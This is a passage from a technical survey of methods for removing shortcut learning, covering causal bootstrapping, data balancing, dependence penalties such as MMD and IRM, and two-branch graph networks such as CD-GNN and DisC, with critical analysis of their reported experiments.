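The method draws scans from all patients and labels each one y, even if the patient's recorded label was different. In an invented example, 500 patients are sick and 500 are healthy, and the biomarker is present in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. In the new "sick" sample, a healthy patient with the biomarker is nine times as likely to appear as a sick patient with it. The 50 healthy patients with the biomarker therefore contribute as much in total as the 450 sick patients with it. Sick and healthy patients each make up half of the new sample, so hidden differences between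 them, such as the hospital that scanned them, no longer predict the new label.

Little and Badawy tested both versions on images of the digits 2 and 6, with brightness as the confounder. They also used the simple version to detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings made by three laboratories, after resampling the recordings to strengthen the link between laboratory and diagnosis. The table shows accuracy on data without confounding.

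| Task | Original training data | Bootstrapped training data |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness recorded | 58% | 93% |
| Digits, brightness unrecorded | 52% | 86% |
| Parkinson's voices, laboratory recorded | 57% | 69% |

In *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021) derived weights for more graphs and tested causal bootstrapping on deep networks. In one experiment, they combined chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston and Stanford so that the hospital strongly predicted atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.58 on data without this association and 0.09 on data with the association reversed. With causal bootstrapping, both figures were 0.73. Ordinary upsampling did at least as well (0.74 and 0.76), which is unsurprising because the two methods should produce much the same data when the hospital is recorded.

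The front-door version of causal bootstrapping is more useful because it works even when nobody has recorded the hospital, which makes upsampling impossible. In that setting it reached an AUC of 0.74 on both test sets. However, Gowda and colleagues generated a synthetic biomarker from the label, so the front-door assumptions held by design.

In *Mechanism Learning*, Mao and Little (2024) used a real mediator, the areas of bleeding that radiologists had marked on brain scans. Their network's performance was stable with and without confounding, while an ordinary network's performance collapsed once they removed the confounding. But they removed it from the test data with the same bootstrap, so the test would not reveal a mistake in the assumed graph.

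Resampling can put copies of the same scan in both the training and test sets, which inflates the test score of a network that has memorised it. Little and Badawy suggest splitting the resampled data so that no original example appears in both sets. They also warn that estimates of P(y | s) become unreliable when S has many variables and the data are limited.

Most importantly, every combination of label and shortcut must occur in the data. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) states this requirement for simulating interventions by resampling. Under perfect confounding, calculating weights for the missing combinations would require dividing by zero. Near-perfect confounding also causes problems. If S agreed with the label in 99% of the 1,000 images, the ten exceptions would each have a weight of 50, the effective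 sample size would be about 40, and subsetting would leave 20 images.

### Balancing when fine-tuning pretrained models

A designer who starts from a pretrained model may need only a small balanced dataset. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset can produce a much more robust model than fine-tuning on a large unbalanced dataset. In last-layer retraining, the version that takes the least compute, the designer trains the whole network as usual, then replaces the final layer and trains only the new layer on held-out data.

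Earlier work had found that last-layer retraining helps even when the held-out data are unbalanced. Hill and colleagues investigated why, using four standard image and text benchmarks. They found that retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data, and large improvements when they were better balanced. Their experiments did not support their initial suspicion that the network compresses its features in a way that favours the majority for training examples but not for unseen ones.

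They give a similar explanation for a method that needs no shortcut labels. The method upweights held-out examples where a first model assigned a low probability to the correct answer. If that model relies on the shortcut, these tend to be the examples where the shortcut fails, so the weights roughly balance the groups. Like other methods that infer the shortcut from a first model's behaviour, this one should fail if the model has mostly learned the causal feature.

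More data from a group doesn't always improve accuracy for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size and varied a group's share from 0% to 100%, which is different from balancing groups jointly with labels. For chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. For skin images, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it was trained on none from that source.

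The distance between groups in the pretrained model's internal features better predicted which groups would benefit from rebalancing. Three common explanations failed to predict this: how rare the group was in the original training data, how badly the model did on it at first, and how uneven its labels were. Alloula and colleagues prove one case of the link with distance. If two groups with the same label have nearly the same distribution of features, and only the last layer is trained, changing the mix of groups can barely change the difference in accuracy between them. An analyst can therefore measure this distance before paying for more data.

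When examples of a combination are scarce, a generative model can create new ones instead of repeating the old ones. *SAGE* (2026) does this without shortcut labels by clustering the training images and generating more for the sparse clusters. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on the waterbird pictures and 85.7% on CelebA, and beat the best earlier methods that don't use shortcut labels by up to 7.7 points across three benchmarks. Generated images help only if they show the rare combination correctly, which is hard to ensure if the generator learned from the same biased data.

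In language models, the shortcut may be a property that nobody recorded, such as the political slant of a financial advice dataset. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies cases where fine-tuning on such data shifts a model's answers on unrelated topics. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an analyst can identify the unrecorded property from how ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The paper argues for removing the correlation between the property and the task, as joint balancing does, while leaving the property itself in the model, because the model may need it for legitimate parts of the task.

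## Penalising dependence between predictions and the shortcut

A designer can add a penalty to the loss instead of balancing the training data. The penalty grows as the predictions Ŷ depend more strongly on the shortcut S. The aim is counterfactual invariance, which means that a prediction would stay the same if S had taken another value.

No dataset can show directly whether a model is counterfactually invariant, because a reviewer writes each review in one mood and nobody sees what they would have written in another. Swapping a few adjectives only approximates the missing text, since mood can also affect a review's length and detail. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive independences, which they call signatures, that any counterfactually invariant model must satisfy and that can be tested on ordinary data.

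### Which independence to require

An invariant model can use only C, the part of the input that S does not influence. Its predictions therefore share every independence between C and S that the causal graph implies. Veitch and colleagues prove three cases:

- **Anti-causal task:** Ŷ ⊥ S | Y, because every path between C and S runs through Y.
- **Causal task with a common cause and no selection:** Ŷ ⊥ S, because the label is a collider and blocks the path between C and S.
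- **Causal task with selection and no common cause:** Ŷ ⊥ S | Y, provided the association is purely spurious, because holding Y fixed closes the path that selection opens.

The theorem gives no signature for a causal task with both a common cause and selection. In fairness research, where S is an attribute such as sex, Ŷ ⊥ S is called demographic parity and Ŷ ⊥ S | Y is called equalised odds.

Invariance also helps when the association between S and Y changes. Suppose new data have the same causal graph and label frequencies as the training data, but a common cause or selection produces a different association between S and Y. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant model with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution also has the lowest expected loss of any invariant model on the new distribution. In causal tasks, this result requires that the association is purely spurious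 and that the effect of any common cause on the label adds to that of C. If the association is purely spurious and every shortcut value occurs with more than one label, no model has a lower worst-case loss across such distributions than this invariant model.

### Computing the penalty on a batch

Veitch and colleagues measure dependence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It uses a kernel k, a function that is large when two predictions are close together. For groups of predictions A and B,

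MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b).

The penalty is zero when predictions have the same distribution in both groups, because they are then as similar across groups, on average, as within them. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only in that case, so it also penalises differences in spread that comparing averages would miss.

Veitch and colleagues trained on batches of 1,024 texts. Each training step works as follows:

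1. Run the model on the batch and record the log-probability it gives each class.
2. For the marginal penalty (Ŷ ⊥ S), compute the MMD between items with S = 0 and items with S = 1. For the conditional penalty (Ŷ ⊥ S | Y), do this separately for each label and add the results.
3. Multiply the penalty by a strength λ, add it to the cross-entropy loss and update the weights.

The conditional penalty needs enough examples of every combination of label and shortcut. If the labels are balanced and S agrees with the label 90% of the time, a batch of 1,024 contains about 51 examples of each rare combination. At 99% agreement, the batch contains about five of each, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

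### The cost of the wrong penalty

In the earlier anti-causal example with 1,000 images, S agrees with the label 90% of the time and C agrees 75% of the time. A model that uses only C predicts the positive class for 70% of images with S = 1 (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25) and 30% of those with S = 0. The marginal penalty penalises this 40-point difference, although the model does not use S. The conditional penalty is zero because the model predicts the positive class for 75% of the positive images and 25% of the negative ones, whatever the value of S.

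To make the two marginal rates equal, the model must either ignore C, which leaves it with 50% accuracy, or respond to S in the opposite direction, like the molecule classifier whose answers were independent of the ring. The second option gives at most 56% accuracy, compared with 75% for the model that uses C alone.

The conditional penalty can also be wrong. In the earlier causal example with 1,200 book and clothing reviews, tone is the shortcut and level of detail is unrelated to it. A model that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review does so for half the positive reviews and half the others, so the marginal penalty is zero. But among reviews that readers found helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 67% of the positive ones and 100% of the others, so the conditional penalty would push the model away from using detail.

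### Experiments on text

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT. In their anti-causal task with meaningless suffixes, the suffix agreed with the review's score 30% of the time. They then swapped the suffixes in the test reviews and measured the percentage of predicted labels that changed. The conditional penalty reduced this percentage to 1.4%, with little effect on accuracy. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties made accuracy much worse.

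They also used real reviews, with the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment, and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal graph made predictions less sensitive to the swaps in both the causal and the anti-causal task. The marginal penalty made models more sensitive in the anti-causal task, as the example above suggests.

The matching penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and the label changed. Sentiment agreed with the label 30% of the time in training, and the unpenalised models lost accuracy as this figure rose in the test data. In the causal task, they did worse than chance when agreement reached 80%. Models with the matching penalty had more stable accuracy, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

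On MNLI's sentence pairs, where negation words are the shortcut, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy with little loss in overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input, which made its predictions independent of the shortcut but reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

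### Auxiliary labels and small samples

The penalty requires a record of S during training but not afterwards. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels*, call such records auxiliary labels. They combine a penalty with the joint balancing weights from the previous section. In an anti-causal task, weights that make Y and S independent also make C and S independent, so the marginal penalty becomes the right one. In the example with 1,000 images, the model that uses only C predicts "positive" for half the weighted images at either value of S. The penalty then has to compare only two groups instead of four. (In causal tasks this combination can backfire, as the book and clothing reviews showed.)

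Makar and colleagues show in theory and experiments that such penalties use limited data more efficiently than standard regularisation, even when there is no shortcut. This is probably because the penalty rules out models that respond to S, which leaves fewer models to choose from.

Many datasets have dozens of auxiliary labels. In *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, Zheng and Makar (2022) give the example of detecting a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina that come with records of the camera and the patient's age, sex and medical history. They show that in anti-causal tasks, a designer needs to deal only with labels that directly affect the image and are associated with the disease. Camera quality may meet both conditions, but sugar intake probably doesn't, because it affects the retina's appearance only through the disease.

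Zheng and Makar select the auxiliary labels with two tests. The first drops a label if it is independent of the disease given the other auxiliary labels. The second keeps a remaining label only if it is associated with the image given the disease and the other labels. Independence tests are unreliable on whole images, so Zheng and Makar train a network to predict the auxiliary labels from the image and run the tests on its outputs instead.

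Calculating balancing weights is also hard with many labels, since most combinations are rare. Zheng and Makar shuffle the disease labels among patients and train a classifier to distinguish shuffled records from real ones. They then weight each record by the classifier's odds that the record is shuffled.

### What independence leaves open

As the earlier coin-toss example showed, a model can satisfy the right signature and still respond to S. Fawkes and Evans calculate how large this response can be when the prediction and S are both binary and S is the only recorded cause of the prediction. If the model predicts "positive" at the same rate q for both values of S, changing S could alter anywhere from none of the predictions to twice the smaller of q and 1 − q. The maximum is 100% of predictions for q = 0.5 and 20% for q = 0.1. They also prove that among discrete causal models that satisfy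 the required independences, those with exact invariance have measure zero, so a model drawn at random would almost never be invariant.

*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a weaker, distributional definition, which requires only that the overall distribution of predictions stays the same when S changes. The coin-toss model meets this definition.

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the gap and add that it can also arise from shortcut values missing from the training data, or from an unrecorded common cause of S and the input. In their experiments, the matching penalty reduced responses to edited text. A response that cancels out on average requires the model to react to S in opposite directions for different items, and minimising the ordinary loss usually does little to favour this. But the edits changed only suffixes or adjectives, so the models may still have responded to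 other traces of sentiment.

A designer who can generate counterfactual inputs can directly penalise changes in the model's prediction when the shortcut changes. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) does this for images where one variable causes another. A generator changes the effect, and the loss rises if the model's prediction of the cause also changes. This penalty targets invariance rather than independence, but only if the generator changes the right features of the image.

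### Invariance across environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs no record of S but does need data from several environments. It looks for a representation Φ on which the same final classifier β is the best one in every environment. In practice, training minimises

(1/|E|) Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ, β) + λ ‖∇β Rₑ(Φ, β)‖²],

where |E| is the number of environments and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The second term is the squared gradient of that loss with respect to the final classifier. It is zero when no small change to the classifier would improve it in that environment.

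Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse when this works. In their linear model with Gaussian features, the best solution uses only causal features if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions. Otherwise, some combination of shortcuts generally looks invariant, and using it gives a lower loss than using the causal features alone.

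For example, suppose two shortcut measurements have equal, independent noise. For positive cases, they average 1 and 2 at hospital A, and 2 and 1 at hospital B. For negative cases, the signs are reversed. Each measurement's relation to the label differs between hospitals, but their sum averages 3 for positive cases and -3 for negative cases at both, with the same noise. The sum would therefore meet IRM's invariance criterion. At a third hospital where both associations are reversed, the sum would be associated with the wrong label.

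A third environment could expose this combination, but in non-linear models extra environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only causal features for inputs near the training environments and all features for inputs elsewhere. Its IRM penalty is tiny because almost no training examples lie outside the first region. In a sufficiently different environment, almost every example lies outside it, and the model behaves like an ordinarily trained one. If the shortcuts' associations are reversed there, its accuracy can be close to zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a model exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but not that training would find it.

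These doubts persist in more recent work. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that the gradient penalty does not reliably produce the intended invariance and can overfit to shortcuts. It proposes extending the penalty to artificial mixtures of environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that tuning and data coverage can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

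### Matching the size of an effect

The methods so far try to remove the shortcut's influence completely. This is too strict if the attribute has some real effect on the label, as when enthusiasm leads reviewers to write more helpful detail. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, instead estimate each attribute's causal effect on the label and train the model to respond by the same amount. For an input x and a version x′ in which only the attribute differs, the penalty is

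[f(x) − f(x′) − estimated effect]².

The method penalises the model for any response to an attribute whose estimated effect is zero, but lets it keep using an attribute with a larger estimated effect, so nobody has to decide in advance which attributes are shortcuts.

The estimates become unreliable when the shortcut is strong. The table shows how one estimator's results change as the shortcut agrees more often with the label or causal variable it accompanies. The true effect is zero in the first three datasets. Kumar and colleagues assume it is also zero for the tweets, where the attribute is the writer's race and the label is sentiment.

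| Dataset | 50% agreement | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, confounder recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic text, confounder hidden | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Handwritten digits | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Tweets | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Kumar and colleagues prove that errors like these need not matter if the estimated effects of the causal attributes still exceed those of the shortcuts by a sufficient factor. But the proof covers a linear classifier on already separated features, and it uses a different penalty, which shrinks a feature's weight more when its estimated effect is smaller. With the penalty above, an estimated effect of 0.70 for the shortcut pushes the model to change its prediction by 0.70 when the shortcut changes.

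In the paper's experiments, the method made models respond less to edits of the shortcut than ordinary training did, with similar or better accuracy. An overestimate can still help if ordinary training would have made the model respond even more strongly. The paper gives no guarantee for anti-causal tasks.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*DeconDTN-Toolkit*, a recent benchmark, found little benefit from most penalties. It tests text classifiers on data from two sources, such as two sets of clinical notes. In training, one label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this. The researchers tried 16 settings for each method on each dataset and reran the best one with five random seeds. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the reversed data.

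| Method | Drug abuse in notes | Hospital mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Conditional adversarial penalty | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Balancing by discarding examples | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The MMD result is not a fair test of Veitch and colleagues' method. The toolkit's version comes from work on matching domains and probably compares the sources without separating the labels, whereas the toolkit's own analysis requires Ŷ ⊥ S | Y. The adversarial penalty, which trains a second network to guess the source, takes the label into account but did no better. The researchers also found that the two sources remained separated in the models' internal features and methods such as MMD could not easily remove this separation. Natural sources can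 differ in vocabulary, topic and style at once, which may make them harder to handle than an artificial suffix.

Another option is to leave the trained model unchanged and average its predictions over edited inputs. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) create a version of each text for every shortcut value and take a weighted average of the model's predictions. They prove that in anti-causal tasks the best weights are P(S | C), the frequency of each shortcut value S among training examples with the same causal content C.

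In the example with 1,000 images, a model trained on the original data gives an image with C = 1 a 96% probability of being positive if S = 1 and 25% if S = 0. Among images with C = 1, 70% have S = 1, so the average weighted by these shares is 75%, the correct probability given C alone. Weighting the two predictions equally gives 61%, so equal weights distort the probabilities, but they still rank the images correctly.

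Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct. Each problem ended with a user's opinion of the solution, and one of the three possible opinions appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. When the test data reversed this association, the models' average AUC was 0.06. Their method, which chooses between estimated and equal weights, raised it to 0.73, compared with 0.69 for models fine-tuned on balanced data. When fine-tuning covered only the answer, not the problem text, the method reached 0.68 and balanced training reached 0.79. The method requires a known shortcut and accurate edits, and Matton and colleagues did not compare it with training penalties.

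## Training separate causal and shortcut branches

Most of the penalties in the previous section require a record of the shortcut S or data from several environments. A designer who has neither can train two networks together, one to learn the shortcut and the other to learn what the first one misses. Wang and colleagues do this in Causal Disentangled GNN (CD-GNN), which classifies the nodes of a graph. It scored higher than most of the methods they compared it with, but their tests can't show whether it removes shortcuts. Tests of an older method with nearly the same design give better evidence because they used deliberately biased data.

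### The steps of CD-GNN

CD-GNN tries to make the two cuts in Wang and colleagues' debiased graph, which separate the shortcut from the prediction and from the causal subgraph. It trains as follows:

1. Give every link and feature in a node's neighbourhood a soft mask value, as in Causal Attention Learning, to divide the neighbourhood into a causal and a shortcut subgraph.
2. Run one graph neural network on the causal subgraph and another on the shortcut subgraph, and pool each result into a vector.
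3. Join the two vectors and pass them to two classifiers, one for each branch.
4. Train the shortcut branch with a loss that plays down the nodes it gets wrong.
5. Train the causal branch with extra weight on those same nodes.
6. Shuffle the shortcut vectors among the nodes in the batch and train both branches again.
7. Penalise any remaining dependence between the causal and shortcut vectors.

The total loss is

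L = L_shortcut + L_causal + λ₁ L_swap + λ₂ L_HSIC,

where the last two terms come from steps 6 and 7, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their strength.

### Which nodes train which branch

The shortcut branch uses generalised cross-entropy. If p is the probability that the branch gives to the correct label, the loss is

(1 − p^q) / q,

with q between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for a node with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for a node with p = 0.1.

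Wang and colleagues describe this as amplifying the shortcut, but the factor is never above 1, so the loss shrinks every gradient and shrinks those of hard nodes most. A single hard node still has more influence than a single easy one. The ordinary gradient on the correct label's score has size 1 − p, so the new sizes are 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 for the hard node and 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.093 for the easy one. If nine nodes fit the shortcut for every one that doesn't, the nine easy nodes together contribute 0.9 under ordinary cross-entropy, the same as the one hard node. Under the generalised loss, the easy nodes contribute 0.84 and the hard node 0.18, so the exception has much less influence on what the branch learns.

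The causal branch uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each node's loss multiplied by

weight = shortcut loss / (shortcut loss + causal loss).

The table compares two nodes to which the causal branch gives the correct label with a probability of 0.5, a loss of 0.7.

| Node | Shortcut branch's probability | Shortcut loss | Gradient factor in shortcut branch | Weight in causal branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
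| Fits the shortcut | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Exception to the shortcut | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

An exception therefore counts about six times as much as a node that fits the shortcut. If 900 nodes fit and 100 don't, the exceptions receive about 40% of the total weight instead of 10%. Joint balancing would give them 50%, but it needs a record of S.

In the formula, a higher causal loss lowers a node's weight, although Wang and colleagues say that the weighting favours nodes that are relatively hard for the causal branch. The causal branch learns mainly from nodes on which the shortcut branch has a high loss. These nodes are exceptions to the shortcut only if the shortcut branch learned the shortcut first.

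Mislabelled nodes also receive high weights. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) proposed the loss for data with labelling errors because it limits the influence of labels to which the network gives a low probability. CD-GNN cannot distinguish a labelling error from an exception to the shortcut. If both branches give a wrong label a probability of 0.1, the node's weight is 0.5, almost four times that of a correctly labelled node that fits the shortcut.

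### Swapped vectors and the independence penalty

Step 6 pairs each causal vector with the shortcut vector of a random node. The causal and shortcut classifiers must each predict the label of the node that supplied their own branch's vector, so each can lower its loss only by using that vector. Like the random pairing in Causal Attention Learning, this step trains for invariance and does not perform backdoor adjustment.

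Step 7 uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For every pair of nodes, it measures how similar their causal vectors are and how similar their shortcut vectors are, centres both sets of similarities around zero, and averages their products. The result is positive if nodes with similar causal vectors also tend to have similar shortcut vectors. With a Gaussian measure of similarity, the result is zero only if the two vectors are independent. Computation time grows with the square of the number of nodes.

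The penalty can push the network away from the correct separation. In the earlier molecule data, the functional group and the ring agree in 82% of molecules. Suppose one vector records only the group and the other only the ring, with +1 for present and −1 for absent. Their covariance is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. If similarity is the product of two values, HSIC is the square of the covariance, here 0.41. So even a perfect separation incurs a penalty, because C and S are associated in the data. Computing HSIC separately for each label would avoid this in graphs where C and S are independent given the label, but CD-GNN doesn't hold the label fixed.

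Wang and colleagues found the best accuracy at λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 0.1, the smallest value of λ₂ in their search. Accuracy fell when λ₂ was 0.3 or more. They attribute the drop to the penalty dominating the total loss, but accuracy would also fall if the penalty removed useful information from the causal vector.

### DisC and the evidence from biased data

The two-network design comes from image classification. *Learning from Failure* (2020) trained one network with generalised cross-entropy to make it rely on the shortcut, and a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "be different" supervision because the final model learns to differ from a deliberately biased one.

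*Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapted the design to whole graphs in a method called DisC. DisC already has the link masks, the two losses and the swapped vectors that CD-GNN applies to single nodes. CD-GNN adds the feature mask and the HSIC penalty.

In DisC, a small network shared across all graphs calculates each link's mask value from the features of the two nodes the link connects. Each classifier's loss updates only its own branch. Swapping starts later in training, after the branches have had time to separate.

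Fan and colleagues tested DisC on images of handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. They converted each image into a graph of up to 75 patches, with each patch's position and average colour as its features. They assigned each class a background colour. The bias is the share of training images that had their class's colour, and the rest had random colours. In the test images, colour was unrelated to class. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for an ordinary GCN and for DisC built on a GCN.

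| Images | Bias 0.8 | Bias 0.9 | Bias 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 50.4 → 82.6 | 29.0 → 78.1 | 13.5 → 63.5 |
| Clothing | 63.6 → 66.9 | 57.2 → 65.3 | 47.7 → 63.9 |
| Japanese characters | 38.5 → 55.5 | 28.4 → 48.1 | 20.7 → 36.6 |

The ordinary GCN at the strongest bias was barely better than guessing among ten digits. When the test images had colours that never appeared in training, DisC reached 65.5% accuracy on digits with a bias of 0.95, compared with 11.9% for the GCN. DisC still lost 19 points on digits as the bias rose from 0.8 to 0.95, so it did not fully remove the shortcut's influence.

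The mask seems to matter a good deal. Fan and colleagues compared DisC with LDD, an image method that also swaps vectors but has no mask, using the same graph networks for both. At a bias of 0.95, LDD with a GCN reached 46.8% on digits. Swapping improved DisC but rarely improved LDD. They suggest that swapping poorly separated vectors produces noisy training examples. DisC with a GCN also did worse when q was 0.1, a value that makes the shortcut branch's loss nearly the same as ordinary cross-entropy.

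These datasets suit the method because background colour is easy to learn, so the shortcut branch is likely to learn it first. Colour is also one of the patch features, so the mask network can identify background links directly. It could not identify a structural shortcut among nodes with identical features, because every link would get the same mask value. In Chen and colleagues' tests, where the shortcut was a subgraph, DisC scored below ordinary training.

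### CD-GNN on seven datasets

Wang and colleagues compared CD-GNN with ten other methods on seven datasets. They used 60% of the nodes for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Heterophily | GCN | Best other method | CD-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 0.76 | 0.603 | 0.630 (GraphSAGE) | 0.676 |
| Squirrel | 0.79 | 0.502 | 0.502 (GCN) | 0.590 |
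| Cornell | 0.88 | 0.487 | 0.793 (CAGNN) | 0.730 |
| Roman-empire | 0.94 | 0.345 | 0.653 (GGCN) | 0.659 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.62 | 0.420 | 0.425 (GGCN) | 0.445 |
| Computers | 0.23 | 0.648 | 0.845 (GAT) | 0.885 |
| Questions | 0.14 | 0.9718 | 0.9719 (CAT) | 0.9720 |

CD-GNN came first on six datasets and tied for second on Cornell, a network of 183 web pages. Cornell's test set has only about 37 pages, so CD-GNN trailed by two or three pages per run. On Questions, its lead of 0.0001 is about one node out of nearly 10,000. Five of the other methods scored 0.9718 on every run, which suggests that they gave every node the more common label. Researchers usually score this dataset by AUC, on which such a model would do no better than chance.

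Wang and colleagues report that most of CD-GNN's improvements over the second-best method are significant at p < 0.01. Only the improvement on Squirrel reaches that level in a standard two-sample t-test on their averages and standard deviations. On Amazon-ratings, for example, CD-GNN leads by 0.020, but its scores have a standard deviation of 0.025.

Removing any one of the four losses noticeably lowered accuracy, which suggests that each one helps but doesn't show that they remove shortcuts. As in Causal Attention Learning's tests on real data, the test data wasn't deliberately shifted from the training data, so a method that removed a shortcut present in both might well lose accuracy.

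Squirrel, the dataset with the clearest gain, contains this kind of shortcut. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* that 2,978 of its 5,201 nodes are duplicates, with the same links and the same web traffic, from which the labels are derived. Chameleon has 1,387 duplicates among 2,277 nodes. Copies of the same page appear in both the training and test sets, so a network can match a test node's neighbourhood to one in the training set and output the same label. Wang and colleagues' node counts match these unfiltered versions.

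Some methods benefit much more from the duplicates than others. When Platonov and colleagues removed them from Squirrel, the best model, FSGNN, fell from 68.9% to 35.9%, while a GCN stayed at about 39%. CD-GNN's lead could therefore come from better use of the duplicates, which would be the opposite of removing a structural shortcut. A test on the filtered data would help settle this.

### Comparison with tuned baselines

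Wang and colleagues say they tuned every baseline by grid search, but several baseline scores are far below published ones. Their GCN scored 64.8% on Computers, with a standard deviation of 19 points. *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (Luo, Shi and Wu, 2024) lists a previously published GCN accuracy of 89.7% on that dataset and reports 94.0% after tuning, also with a 60/20/20 split. CD-GNN's 88.5% is below both of these figures.

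The pattern is similar on other datasets. Ma and colleagues' tuned GCN reached 68% on Chameleon, about the same as CD-GNN. *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily* (2024) reports 45.0% for a GCN on Amazon-ratings, compared with CD-GNN's 44.5%. It also reports 62.1% on Roman-empire for a network that ignores the links. Most of CD-GNN's 31-point lead over the GCN on that dataset may therefore come from using each node's own features better. GraphSAGE, which handles those features separately, reached 61.5% in Wang and colleagues' own comparison. Differences in how the papers split the data could explain small gaps, but not a 25-point gap.

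This problem is common in research on heterophily. *Revealing the Pitfalls and Re-Evaluating the Advancement of Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2024) lists a lack of tuning among the main obstacles to fair evaluation. Luo and colleagues found that three standard networks, once tuned, matched or beat newer graph transformers on 17 of 18 datasets. On heterophilic graphs, much of the improvement came from residual connections, which add a node's previous vector to its new one.

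### What the guarantee assumes

Wang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee concerns the gain from message passing. Let β again be the share of message weight that comes from shortcut neighbours in an ordinary network, and β_C the same share in the causal branch. Suppose that shortcut neighbours have the node's own label less often than its other neighbours do, by at least Δ. The weighted probability that a neighbour shares the node's label is then higher in the causal branch by at least

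Δ(β − β_C),

apart from a small error term, and the gain is higher too.

The theorem assumes that β_C is small after training, but none of the losses directly limits it. If shortcut links end up in the causal mask, the assumption fails.

A higher gain also doesn't always separate the classes better, since a negative gain can keep them apart too. In the earlier example with four neighbours, the gain is −0.28 if three quarters of the message weight comes from the shortcut. Cutting that share to 5%, with everything else unchanged, raises the gain to 0.17 but brings the classes closer together.

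### Why averaging cannot isolate a subgraph

The network's architecture also limits what these losses can achieve. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* that a network such as GCN gives a node's neighbours fixed weights, so it cannot separate a causal subgraph from the rest of the neighbourhood.

For example, suppose a node has one causal neighbour and one shortcut neighbour, each with a single feature. If the causal neighbour has the value 1 and the shortcut neighbour 0, the average is 0.5. If the values are the other way round, the average is still 0.5, and no later calculation on that average can tell the two cases apart. A mask that gives the causal neighbour a weight of 1 and the shortcut neighbour a weight of 0 produces 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. (With several layers and informative features, a GCN can sometimes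 shrink the vectors of shortcut neighbours before it averages them, so the limit is not absolute.)

In a two-branch model built on GCNs, the mask therefore has to separate the causal parts of the graph from the shortcuts. GAT's learned weights can partly separate them, but a mask may still help. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* proposes CIA-LRA, a method that includes a mask. Built on GAT, CIA-LRA averaged 65.4% on four shifted versions of a citation network, compared with 63.4% without the mask.

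The paper also explains why methods that compare environments can fail on graphs. In its model, a node's label depends on causal features within a certain number of links. A network has to learn both that distance and the right features, and a GCN with a different number of layers averages over the wrong neighbourhood. The paper proves that IRM then has several solutions, some of which use the shortcut. The same is true of VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments.

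CIA-LRA needs no record of environments. It trains the model to give similar vectors to nearby nodes with the same label, with the most weight on pairs that have similar shares of same-label neighbours but very different mixes of other labels among their neighbours. These pairs should share causal features but differ in their shortcuts. The table shows average accuracy on six tests where the association between the shortcut and the label changed.

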